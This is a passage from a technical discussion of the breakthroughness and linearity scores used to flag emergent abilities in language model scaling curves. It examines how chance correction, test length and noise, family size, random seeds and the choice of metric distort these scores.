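Correcting for random guessing is a change of this kind. On a test with four options per question, a common correction subtracts 25 points from the accuracy and divides by 0.75, so that guessing becomes 0% and a perfect result stays at 100%. This can make a plot much easier to read, but it doesn't change linearity or breakthroughness. A researcher who wants the scores to account for guessing needs another method, such as counting a curve only if the small models are near chance.

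Correcting for chance does change breakthroughness if negative results are also replaced with zero. Suppose chance is 25% and six models have accuracies of 24, 25, 23, 26, 25 and 85%. Breakthroughness is 31, with or without the ordinary correction. If negative results are set to zero, the corrected scores are 0, 0, 0, 1.33, 0 and 80%, and breakthroughness rises to 60. It rises because this step removes some of the variation among the small models, which is what the median measures.

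Averaging can have a similar effect. If a task's subtasks have different chance levels, correcting each one for chance stretches their curves by different amounts, so the average of the corrected curves may have a different shape from the average of the raw ones.

The other consequence is that breakthroughness doesn't measure the absolute size of a jump. Performances of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 65% have a breakthroughness of 64 and end with a jump of 60 points. Dividing them all by 600 leaves the breakthroughness at 64 but shrinks the final jump to 0.1 points. An accuracy test would need 60,000 questions to produce this example, because each of the smaller increments is one six-hundredth of a point. A metric based on probabilities, such as the Brier score, can register differences that small on a test of any length. High breakthroughness on such a metric could therefore belong to a model family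 that barely improved.

Setting a minimum range before looking at the results would exclude these cases. Readers can't apply such a rule themselves if a paper reports only the scores, so the paper should also report the signed range.

### How much of "emergence" breakthroughness measures

Schaeffer and colleagues define emergent abilities by two properties: sharpness, a seemingly instantaneous change from absent to present, and unpredictability, meaning that nobody could foresee the model size at which the change happens. Breakthroughness measures a version of sharpness. A high value means that the model family's scores covered a range many times larger than the typical change from one model size to the next, so most of the progress must have come in a minority of the steps.

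Breakthroughness is less useful for judging whether an ability is absent in small models and present in large ones, as the definition given by Wei and colleagues requires. A model family that stays around 60% on a two-option test and then jumps to 95% doesn't meet that definition, since its small models already have some of the ability. A family that moves from 25.0% to 25.1% on a four-option test doesn't meet it either, since its large models are still close to guessing. Yet either can have a breakthroughness as high as that of a family that jumps from guessing to near-perfect answers. Berti and colleagues regard the size of the improvement as one of the important ideas that Wei and colleagues added to older definitions of emergence, but breakthroughness doesn't measure it.

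Breakthroughness also doesn't measure how unpredictable a curve is. The doubling curve in the table of shapes is easy to predict from its first few values, yet its breakthroughness is 7.75, against 5 for the straight line. Two curves can also get the same score when one is much harder to forecast than the other. The example from Berti and colleagues has a breakthroughness of 8.5, and so does the same curve with its increments reversed. In the original, the first three models are at 5, 10 and 20%. Predicting that the last increment will repeat gives 30% for the fourth model, which is 60 points below the true figure of 90%. In the reversed curve, the first three models are at 5, 75 and 85%, and the same rule predicts 95%, which is 5 points above the true figure, again 90%.

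Measuring unpredictability requires fitting a trend to the smaller models' scores, using it to predict the scores of the largest models, and comparing the predictions with the actual results. Lourie and colleagues explain that such forecasts fail for emergent and U-shaped curves because the function that describes one part of the curve no longer applies to the rest. The size of the error depends on the forecasting method as well as the task, and a good method would use the distances between model sizes, which breakthroughness discards. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a high score "only suggests emergence", and they checked their results against the labels that Wei and colleagues assigned by eye.

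## Checking a score against test noise and the number of models

The late-jump family from the worked example, with performances of 1, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 90%, has a breakthroughness of 89 because its median increment is one percentage point. On a test of 100 questions, one point is one answer. The five smaller models could all have a true ability of about 2% and differ only by chance. If so, a test of 10,000 questions would shrink the median increment to about 0.13 points and raise breakthroughness to roughly 660, with no change in the models.

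### How test noise gets into the denominator

A test is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked about a skill. Suppose a model would answer a fraction $p$ of all such questions correctly and takes a test of $n$ questions, each marked 0 or 1. The standard error, which is the typical gap between its measured and true performance, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula and recommends reporting the standard error beside every result. For a model that scores 25%, the standard error is 4.33 points with 100 questions and 0.43 points with 10,000.

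An increment contains the errors of two models' scores. If those errors are independent and equal in size, the increment's standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single score, or 6.12 points with 100 questions. Half of all draws from a normal distribution fall within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean. Where the curve is flat and every true increment is zero, the median absolute increment is therefore about 0.6745 × 6.12, or 4.13 points.

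Errors of this size are common on real tests. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues studied 13 benchmarks using more than 280 models, many of them checkpoints from the same training runs. For COPA, which has 100 questions about causes and effects, the 95% interval around a model's performance averaged 8.3 points on either side. For HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions about how a passage continues, it averaged 0.93 points.

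BIG-bench tasks also differ in their number of examples. Ye and colleagues removed subtasks with fewer than 100 examples because small samples can make the results vary a lot. Xia and colleagues evaluated only multiple-choice tasks with fewer than 1,000 examples to save computation. Even with 1,000 questions, noise alone produces a median increment of about 1.3 points where accuracy is flat at 25%.

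### What noise alone scores

Suppose that every model in a family has the same true performance, so the whole curve is noise. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of $N$ independent normal draws is a known constant, 2.53 standard errors for six models. The median increment is about 0.95 standard errors and the root mean square is 1.41. Dividing the expected range by each of these gives approximate typical sizes for the two scores:

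| Models | Expected range, in standard errors | Typical size of $B$ | Typical size of $L$ | $\sqrt{m}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.33 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 2.53 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.24 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 3.00 |

The sign is random, because the model with the highest result is equally likely to be smaller or larger than the model with the lowest. Linearity is below $\sqrt{m}$, the minimum for a curve that never falls, as expected for a curve that goes up and down. The standard error cancels out of both scores, so a longer test doesn't change this baseline.

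Individual curves can score much higher than these typical values because the median of only five increments is sometimes tiny by chance. By a rough calculation, about one in 100 noise-only curves for a six-model family has a breakthroughness with an absolute value above 10, and half of those are positive. Screening 9,000 such curves would therefore turn up about 45 with scores above +10.

### The same jump on tests of different lengths

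Now suppose that true performance stays at 25% over most model sizes and then jumps to 75%. With 100 questions, the range is about 50 points and the median increment is 4.13, so breakthroughness is about 12. With 10,000 questions, the median increment is 0.413 and breakthroughness is about 121. Writing the jump as $J$, with performance as a fraction,

$$B \approx \frac{J\sqrt{n}}{0.95\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

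Breakthroughness therefore grows with the square root of the test's length, although the true curve is the same.

This calculation assumes that there are many model sizes, that most are on the plateau, and that their errors are independent. In small families, two other effects change the score. The jump is itself one of only a few increments, so including it moves the median to a larger noise increment and lowers the score. The lowest measured result also tends to be below 25%, because it is the minimum of several noisy results on the plateau, and this raises the score. The next table includes both effects for families in which only the largest model is above the plateau.

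| Models | $B$, 100 questions | $B$, 10,000 questions | $L$, 100 questions | $L$, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 82 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 10 | 95 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 12 | 107 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Linearity hardly changes with the number of questions in a test because the jump in performance dominates its divisor. This makes it much safer than breakthroughness for comparing tasks of different lengths, provided that the model families have the same number of models.

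A task's breakthroughness rank depends partly on how many questions its test has. The table below applies the formula to an invented model family that stays at chance and then gains 25 points, using the question counts and chance levels that Madaan and colleagues give for five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Chance | Median increment from noise, in points | $B$ for a 25-point jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
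| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 50% | 4.8 | 5 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 1,165 | 25% | 1.2 | 21 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 50% | 1.1 | 22 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 10,042 | 25% | 0.41 | 61 |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 14,042 | 25% | 0.35 | 72 |

On COPA, the jump would get about the same breakthroughness as a perfectly straight line through six models.

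The height of the plateau also affects breakthroughness, because the standard error shrinks as performance approaches zero. With 10,000 questions, a jump from 1% to 51% has a breakthroughness of about 527, compared with 121 for a jump from 25% to 75%. Open-ended tasks, where weak models get almost nothing right, therefore have an advantage over multiple-choice tasks when tasks are ranked by breakthroughness.

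Breakthroughness stops growing with test length if the plateau isn't perfectly flat. For example, if the true performances are 25, 26, 27, 28, 29 and 75%, their breakthroughness is 50, and a longer test brings the measured score closer to 50. Few real plateaus are likely to be exactly flat, so the score from a very long test should eventually reflect the models' performance rather than test noise. The length needed depends on the true differences between successive models, which the researcher doesn't know in advance.

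### Shared and related questions

Models in one family usually take the same test, so their errors are not independent. If the test happens to contain unusually easy questions, every model's result goes up together and the increments don't change. Miller gives the standard error of a difference in terms of the correlation between two models' marks on the individual questions. When both models have the same standard error and their correlation is $r$, it simplifies to

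$$\text{SE}_{\text{increment}} = \text{SE}\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

A correlation of 0.5 shrinks the noise in each increment by a factor of 1.41 and raises the breakthroughness of the plateau-and-jump curve on 100 questions from 12 to 17. A correlation of 0.9 raises it to 38. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, and models trained on the same text may well agree more. Small models can also agree for reasons unrelated to skill. If they all favour the first option, they will give nearly identical answers, and the median increment will be close to zero.

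If test noise is equally correlated between all pairs of models, the noise-only baseline does not change, because the range and the increments shrink by the same factor. But if the noise is more strongly correlated between neighbouring sizes than between distant ones, the increments shrink more than the range, and even a model family whose true performance does not change with size will typically score above the values in the baseline table.

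Related questions have the opposite effect. When several questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so the test provides less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would. Miller calculated standard errors with and without allowing for such groups, using results from Anthropic models. Allowing for them raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points on DROP, a reading test, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages. If the noise in the increments rose by the same factor as on DROP, a breakthroughness of 121 would fall to about 40.

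### More models, higher scores

A straight line has equal increments, so its breakthroughness with $N$ models is $N-1$. A line through six models scores 5, and the same line through 101 models scores 100, more than the late-jump family's 89. The score rises because the extra models divide the same total rise into smaller increments.

A breakthroughness of 8 therefore means something different in each family. It is above the straight-line value of 7 for GPT-3's eight models and below the value of 12 for LaMDA's thirteen. PaLM's three models can't reach 8.

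Dividing the score by $N-1$ gives every straight line a value of 1, but it doesn't make other shapes comparable. In the plateau-and-jump example with 100 questions, breakthroughness rises only from 10 to 12 as the family grows from six models to ten, so dividing would lower the result from about 2 to 1.3. It is better to compare each score with the values that flat, straight and jumping curves give for the same number of models.

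Extra models can also lower breakthroughness. Schaeffer and colleagues list too few measurements among larger models as one reason why smooth progress can look abrupt. Suppose four models have performances of 2, 3, 5 and 65%, which gives a breakthroughness of 31.5. If the developer then trains two models with sizes between those of the two largest, and they reach 20 and 42%, breakthroughness drops to 4.2 because the new models fill the gap in sizes that had made progress look abrupt.

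Noise limits both effects. Suppose true performance rises in a straight line from 25% to 75% over 101 sizes, so each increment is half a percentage point. With 100 questions per model, the noise in each increment is over ten times as large, and breakthroughness is about 13 instead of the 100 it would be without noise, which is almost the same as the 12 for a plateau and a jump.

### Families of three or four models

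With three models the two scores are equal, so a straight line gets a breakthroughness of 2 and a clean jump gets only 1.41, even though the score was meant to rank the jump higher. Some of the tasks that Wei and colleagues labelled emergent showed their jump only in PaLM, and breakthroughness calculated from PaLM's three models alone could not identify them.

Three results are also weak evidence for the direction of a trend. If all three models have the same ability, their results will still be in rising order one time in six by chance. With four models, this happens one time in 24.

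Four models give only three increments, and the score can then be very large but depends on a single comparison between two models. If the jump comes last, the median is the larger of the two increments on the plateau. Suppose four models score 25, 27, 26 and 75% on a 100-question test. The median increment is 2 points and breakthroughness is 25. If the second model had got one more question wrong, the results would be 25, 26, 26 and 75%, and breakthroughness would be 50.

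The four GPT-3 sizes in OpenAI's API are one such family. With so few models, their individual results are more informative than either score.

### Measuring small models more finely

A 100-question test can't measure a success rate of one in a thousand, because its scores change in steps of one percentage point. One remedy is to add questions. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, and found that all the GPT-3 models they tested scored above chance on both.

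Another remedy is to ask the same questions many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. A model generates random answers to a question until $r$ of them are correct. If this takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. They set $r$ to 1 or 2 and stopped after 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, depending on the task. With $r = 1$, a model that first succeeds on its 5,000th attempt gets 0.0002 for that question, where an ordinary test would almost certainly record a zero.

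They trained two series of models at seven sizes, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and general text. They used the six smaller sizes to predict the results of the largest. The tests were HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and samples from two BIG-bench tasks: 47 questions from date understanding and 41 from emoji movie, where the model names a film from a row of emojis.

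One prediction method fitted a curve to the average over all questions. The other fitted a separate curve to each question, using the models' prediction error on the correct answers when successes were too rare.

| Test and model series | Measured success rate, 2.4 billion parameters | Error of the fit to the average | Error of the fit to each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
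| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | +21.3% | +2.9% |
| Date understanding, code and text | 0.346% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
| Emoji movie, code and text | 0.261% | −8.7% | +19.3% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 0.05% error, but that is the best of these results, and the predictions extend only from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters. The measurements are still useful because an ordinary test would most likely show zero at a success rate of 0.346%. A model answering each of the 47 date questions once would get 0.16 right on average.

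Two HumanEval problems illustrate this effect on breakthroughness. On the harder one, the six smaller models had success rates of 0, 0, 0, 0.06, 0.19 and 0.81%. If each model had answered once, the most likely outcome would have been six failures, which would leave the score undefined. The unrounded rates give a breakthroughness of 13 and a linearity of 2.84. On the easier problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% to 79.7%, giving a breakthroughness of 3.86 and a linearity of 4.10. Averaging the two problems' success rates gives a breakthroughness of 3.87, so the harder problem has almost no effect on the combined score. Hu and colleagues fitted questions separately for this reason.

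Breakthroughness can be high even when success rates are measured finely. If the success rate rises tenfold with each model size, from 0.001% to 100% over six models, the curve is perfectly regular, but its breakthroughness is 111. With PassUntil, the median reflects real increments instead of noise, but those increments can be very small.

The estimate $r/K$ is too high on average, which matters at these low rates. Hu and colleagues prove that it is a maximum likelihood estimate, the rate that makes the observed number of attempts most probable. For a true rate of one in a thousand, the estimate averages about twice the true value when $r$ is 2 and about seven times when $r$ is 1. The bias shrinks as success becomes more common, so it inflates small models' results more than large ones' and tends to lower breakthroughness. Using $(r-1)/(K-1)$ removes the bias if $r$ is at least 2 and sampling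 doesn't stop early.

PassUntil also applies less widely than Hu and colleagues' phrase "infinite resolution" suggests. It doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because random guesses soon succeed and can hide the small models' progress. Lucky matches can also distort results on open-ended tasks, and Hu and colleagues removed nine of their 50 emoji questions because the film titles were common words, such as "it". In a further experiment on eight BIG-bench tasks with unusual patterns to copy, one or both of the smallest models still scored zero on three tasks after 100,000 attempts per question. On the other five, better measurement produced smooth curves, but they were still not easy to extrapolate because progress accelerated with size beyond what the fitted law allowed.

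### Checks to run

The quickest check is to compare the median increment with 0.95 standard errors, calculating the standard error from performance on the plateau. In the late-jump family, if the test has 100 questions, the standard error at 2% is 1.4 points, so noise alone would give a median increment of about 1.3 points. The observed median is 1 point, so the divisor may be entirely noise.

A bootstrap shows how much the score depends on the particular questions. It needs every model's mark on every question:

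1. Draw $n$ questions at random from the test's $n$ questions, putting each one back so that it can come up again.
2. Recompute every model's performance on that same draw.
3. Recompute $L$, $B$ and $B/L$.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of each score.

Using the same draw of questions for all the models preserves the correlation between their errors. If the questions come in related groups, each draw should consist of whole groups. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average but allows it for complicated estimators, which surely include a range divided by a median.

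When the plateau is flat, the bootstrap scores tend to be too low. The observed increments already contain noise and each bootstrap draw adds the same amount again, so the median increment in the draws is typically about 1.41 times too large. A family whose measured breakthroughness is 12 may have bootstrap scores centred near 8.5. The interval is a good guide to whether the score is stable, but it is not an exact 95% confidence interval.

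A researcher who has only average performances can simulate each model's number of correct answers from its observed accuracy. This simulation treats the models' errors as independent and usually overstates the noise in the increments.

A bootstrap over the test questions measures only the variation from drawing new questions. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this from the variation between repeated runs of the same model. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) estimates the two separately, by comparing repeated runs on the original test and then comparing bootstrap versions of the test for each run. Training a new model of the same size from another seed can also change the result, as *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports for models trained from ten seeds per size.

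Dropping one model at a time shows whether a single result decides the score. For the late-jump family, it gives:

| Model dropped | Remaining performances | $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 1, 3, 2, 90 | 56.3 |
| Second | 1, 1, 3, 2, 90 | 56.3 |
| Third | 1, 2, 3, 2, 90 | 89 |
| Fourth | 1, 2, 1, 2, 90 | 89 |
| Fifth | 1, 2, 1, 3, 90 | 56.3 |
| Sixth | 1, 2, 1, 3, 2 | 2 |

Without the largest model, the score falls below the five-model noise baseline. This happens in any family where only the last model is above the plateau, so it doesn't prove that the jump is an accident. A second model above the plateau would be much stronger evidence that the jump is real, because the jump would still appear if either model were removed.

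To get reference values for a model family, a researcher can simulate several thousand flat curves at the family's average performance and several thousand straight ones between its lowest and highest results, using the same number of models and questions as the real test. The share of simulated curves that score at least as high as the real one shows how easily noise or steady progress could have produced the real score. It also helps to simulate curves with a flat plateau and one jump. If these typically score 10 and the real score is also 10, there is no reason to rank the task below another that scored 95 on a longer test.

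A report of breakthroughness should also include the ratio $B/L$, because the ratio's reference values depend less on the number of models. It is 1 for any noise-free straight line and typically about 1.5 for noise alone. But the ratio still depends on test length. For six models with the jump from 25% to 75%, it is about 4.4 with 100 questions and 42 with 10,000. A useful entry for the late-jump family would therefore list six models and 100 questions, a breakthroughness of 89 with its bootstrap interval, a $B/L$ of 39, and a range of 2 to 89 when one model is left out.

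## Recomputing the scores across random seeds

Retraining a whole model family from different random seeds could change the shape of its scaling curve, even on a test of unlimited length. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, an early version of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied how much the shape changes. They computed linearity and breakthroughness separately for each seed on the same task, rather than once per task as is usual.

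### Counting and adding past the training length

They trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, counting from one number to another and reverse-order addition. In the addition task, the model adds two numbers and writes the last digit of the answer first. Each digit carries a label for its place, so the answer to 34 plus 28 is a labelled 2 followed by a labelled 6.

The test problems were longer than any in training, with 60 numbers instead of 30 for counting and 40 digits instead of 35 for addition. The metric was exact string match.

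Zhao and colleagues used 250 seeds at every size for counting and 200 for addition. They varied width and depth separately, with eight widths and five depths for counting and seven widths and eight depths for addition, for a total of roughly 6,000 training runs. They tested each addition model on 64,000 examples, which keeps the standard error to at most 0.2 percentage points, so test noise can't explain large differences between seeds.

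Each seed's scaling curve combines the runs with that seed number at every model size. On the counting task, seed 93 had the highest breakthroughness and seed 205 the highest linearity, although the training data and settings were the same. The contrast also appears in a plot of the top five seeds on each score, for both tasks, so it doesn't depend on one unusual pair of seeds. The paper prints the curves without their $L$ and $B$ values, so readers can't compare them with scores from other studies.

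The curves differ because, at many sizes, some runs almost always fail on the longer problems, others mostly succeed, and few are in between. Among counting models with two layers, for example, about a quarter of the seeds fail. With one layer, every seed fails at length 60, despite near-perfect results at length 30.

A grammar task in the same study shows how clusters could arise. The model has to turn a statement into a question, and most of its training examples fit either of two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main auxiliary verb. Both rules work on simple sentences, but for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" On a test of such sentences, a model scores close to 100% if it has learned the correct rule and close to 0% if it has learned the other.

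### From two clusters to a jump, a line or a zigzag

Suppose a task has the following clusters at six model sizes. All the numbers are invented.

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a failed run, % | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Accuracy of a successful run, % | 60 | 67 | 74 | 81 | 88 | 95 |
| Chance of success, % | 10 | 26 | 42 | 58 | 74 | 90 |
| Average accuracy over many runs, % | 6.9 | 18.9 | 32.8 | 48.7 | 66.4 | 86.1 |

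No row contains a jump. But a developer who trains one model per size gets a single draw from each column, either a failure or a success, and the sequence of draws determines the shape of the curve:

| Runs drawn, smallest size first | Performance | $L$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six successes | 60, 67, 74, 81, 88, 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Five failures, one success | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 95 | 2.33 | 94 |
| Three failures, three successes | 1, 2, 3, 81, 88, 95 | 2.67 | 13.4 |
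| Alternating failures and successes | 1, 67, 3, 81, 5, 95 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| One success, at the fourth size | 1, 2, 3, 81, 5, 6 | 1.64 | 80 |
| Average over many runs | 6.9, 18.9, 32.8, 48.7, 66.4, 86.1 | 4.93 | 5 |

When every draw comes from the same cluster, the curve follows that cluster's gradual rise and linearity is highest. A single switch from failure to success produces a jump, and breakthroughness is highest when the switch comes late, because most increments are then the one-point steps between failed runs. If the switch comes after the third size, the median increment is one of the seven-point steps between successful runs, and breakthroughness drops from 94 to 13.4.

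Repeated switching between low and high performance produces a zigzag and brings both scores close to 1. A single drop back to low performance can be enough. For example, with performances of 1, 2, 3, 81, 5 and 95, three of the five increments are large, so breakthroughness is only 1.24 even though the largest model does very well.

The lone success at the fourth size is more worrying. It creates one large increase and one large decrease, but neither affects the median, so breakthroughness is 80 for a family whose largest model gets 6% right. Linearity is 1.64, below the minimum of 2.24 for a six-model curve that never falls, so a reader who checks both scores can see the problem.

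If the draws at different sizes are independent, about 4% of seeds would produce five failures and then a success, and about 0.4% would produce six successes. Among 250 seeds, we should therefore expect nine or ten of the first kind and one of the second. About 44% of seeds would switch only once, from failure to success. About 55% would go from success back to failure at least once as the models grew.

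### Which parts change gradually

The addition results resemble this example. Zhao and colleagues compared the mode (the most common accuracy) with the mean at each size, and found that the mode jumped at a certain size while the mean rose more evenly. In the invented example, the mode is failure at the first three sizes and success at the last three, because success becomes more likely than failure at the fourth size. The median over seeds would jump at the same place, so summarising several seeds by their median can still produce a sharp curve from a gradual change in the odds.

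They then counted an addition run as successful if its accuracy was above 20%. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose gradually with size, except between two and three layers, where the results changed from a single cluster of failures to two clusters, one of them already highly accurate. A similar change occurred when the width reached two attention heads (the units that gather information from other positions in the text). The researchers interpret these points as the minimum capacity needed to learn the task.

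So size does have an abrupt effect in this experiment, but it occurs at a smaller size than the jump that a typical single run would show. Between those two sizes, models can learn the skill, but most runs don't. The evidence for gradual change elsewhere is limited by the small number of sizes, since a model can't have, for example, two and a half layers.

Variation across seeds also helps explain the U-shaped curve on the counting task as the models became wider. The average among successful runs, here those above 50%, improved throughout, and the dip came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded. With only one run per size, the curve could miss the dip entirely or show a collapse instead, so either score could have the opposite sign.

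### The test on larger models

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it using two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. For each seed, they replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with different random values, then continued training on a mixture of English news and practice questions for MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects.

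With 5% practice questions in the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored close to 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't answer with one of the options. At 10%, the copies formed two clusters, one still near zero and the other at or above 25%. When the share exceeded 20%, every copy beat guessing. The larger model beat guessing with every seed at a share of just 10%.

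The early version of the study used 20 seeds. Berti and colleagues report that the revised version used 80, although the paper's appendix still gives 20 for each mixture with the larger model. They also describe a check with a continuous loss, which is based on the probabilities a model assigns and has no pass/fail threshold. A dip test, which measures how far a distribution departs from having a single peak, gave p-values below 0.001 for mixtures with 10% and 20% practice questions, meaning that single-peaked results would rarely look so divided by chance. Clusters of weak models were also visible in the loss but not in accuracy.

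The clusters are therefore unlikely to come only from marking answers right or wrong, though this doesn't settle whether a continuous metric removes the jump from a scaling curve. The experiment is weaker evidence about linearity and breakthroughness, because with two model sizes both scores can only be 1 or −1, whatever the seeds.

All the copies of a given Qwen model also shared the lower layers that Alibaba had trained. Independent training runs would differ in those layers too, which could make the clusters either more or less distinct. The copies also had to relearn, in part, how to answer in the required format. The original 0.5-billion-parameter model already scored 39.5% on MMLU, so the near-zero scores don't show that models of that size sometimes fail to acquire the knowledge.

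### Stable benchmarks, unstable skills

Repeated training from scratch often gives much steadier results. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia, an open family of language models, at five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. Accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks was generally consistent across the seeds of each size. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both were 410-million-parameter models with spikes in their training loss.

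However, their outlier rule wouldn't have detected evenly sized clusters. It flagged runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their model size. If five of ten seeds scored 0% and the other five 80%, every run would be about one standard deviation from the average, so none would be flagged. The narrow spread in their plots is better evidence against large clusters. On four of the eight benchmarks, all the models performed at chance, so those benchmarks couldn't show whether only some seeds had learned the skill.

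*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports similar stability in a larger model. Three training runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had average benchmark scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. Differences this small act much like test noise. On a plateau, they would produce a median increment of about a quarter of a point, which limits breakthroughness, but they would hardly create a false jump of 50 points.

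Narrower tests of Pythia models gave different results. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues also used ten seeds at each of the five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated string by predicting 9 after the numbers from 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters.

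The point in training when a model learned the task also varied between seeds, with larger models learning it earlier on average. This suggests one way the odds of success can rise gradually with size. If each run learns the skill suddenly and at an unpredictable time, but larger models tend to learn it earlier, more of the larger models will have it by the end of training.

The researchers tested each skill with a single example and found that models learned different examples of the same task at different times. A benchmark averages over hundreds of examples and usually many skills, so sudden gains on individual questions can produce a gradual rise in the average score. Seed variation is therefore a bigger concern for breakthroughness on narrow tasks, such as modified arithmetic, than on broad averages. But nobody has shown that BIG-bench's breakthrough tasks split into clusters in models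 the size of GPT-3.

### What one run per size can support

Seeds 93 and 205 were the extremes of 250, so they show how different two curves can be but not how often such curves occur. The distribution of $L$ and $B$ over all the seeds would show that. Zhao and colleagues also note that the starting values a seed produces in a small model are not meaningfully related to those it produces in a larger one. A shared order of training data could still make the results of models with the same seed somewhat related.

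Any other combination of one run per size would be about as legitimate. With 250 runs at each of five depths, there are nearly a trillion possible curves, and grouping the runs by seed number gives only 250 of them. Drawing several thousand combinations at random would show the range of scores much better and would require no more training.

Most published scaling curves have one run per size, but their scores still accurately describe the trained models. A company that wants to know which of its eight models can do three-digit addition doesn't need to consider others it might have trained. However, the scores can't establish that a skill requires a certain number of parameters, or that performance would jump at the same size in a second family trained the same way. In their summary for general readers, Zhao and colleagues also warn against using a single model to judge what models of its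 size can do.

A jump that appears only at the largest size is the least reliable, because one lucky run could produce it. If models at several larger sizes also succeed, that is better evidence that success is common at those sizes, although the jump might move by a size or two in another set of runs. Performance on modified arithmetic rose sharply in both GPT-3, at 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, at 68 billion, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain both rises. Luck and differences in training could still explain part of the gap between those two sizes.

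If training can be repeated, extra runs are most useful at the model sizes on either side of the jump, but a few may not be enough. If a quarter of runs fail, as with the two-layer counting models, three seeds will all land in the same cluster 44% of the time, compared with 6% for ten seeds. The share of successful runs at each size should be reported with the scores, because it can't be read from an average curve or a single run's curve. In the invented example, the curve of average performance has a breakthroughness of 5, while about one individual curve in 25 scores 94.

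## Choosing the metric before computing the score

The same model outputs can have a breakthroughness of 5 under one metric and 93 under another. The difference comes entirely from the rule for marking the answers, not from noise or random seeds.

### From single tokens to whole answers

Schaeffer and colleagues explain the difference with a short mathematical model. They assume that a family's error in predicting each token falls smoothly as the models grow. They measure this error by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct token. For a model with $S$ parameters, and with constants $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$, the cross-entropy and the probability $p$ of a correct token are

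$$\text{cross-entropy} = \left(\frac{S}{c}\right)^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad p = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{S}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

Exact string match gives credit only if all $k$ tokens of an answer are correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, the two metrics they compare are approximately

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^k \qquad\qquad \text{token edit distance} \approx k(1-p)$$

Edit distance falls linearly as per-token accuracy $p$ rises, but exact match is $p$ raised to the length of the answer, so its curve bends more for longer answers. A model needs to get 87% of tokens right to have an even chance of a perfect 5-token answer, and 96.6% for a perfect 20-token answer.

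Suppose six models get 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100% of tokens right. The table shows their exact-match results for answers of three lengths.

| Tokens correct, % | Exact match, 5 tokens, % | Exact match, 10 tokens, % | Exact match, 20 tokens, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.1 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| 60 | 7.8 | 0.60 | 0.004 |
| 70 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| 80 | 32.8 | 10.7 | 1.15 |
| 90 | 59.0 | 34.9 | 12.2 |
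| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **$B$** (5 for tokens correct) | 6.1 | 12.6 | 93 |
| **$L$** (5 for tokens correct) | 4.15 | 3.19 | 2.53 |

The 5-token curve is bent, with a last increment almost nine times its first, but its breakthroughness is only 6.1. With 20 tokens, the four smaller models all score close to zero, so the median increment is about one percentage point and breakthroughness is 93.

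A long answer isn't enough to produce this effect. If six models get 90, 92, 94, 96, 98 and 100% of tokens right, their exact-match scores on 20-token answers are 12, 19, 29, 44, 67 and 100%. Breakthroughness is then only 5.8, because even the smallest model sometimes gets a whole answer right. Breakthroughness rises sharply when most of the models are near the bottom of the metric's range, and mild curvature adds little to it.

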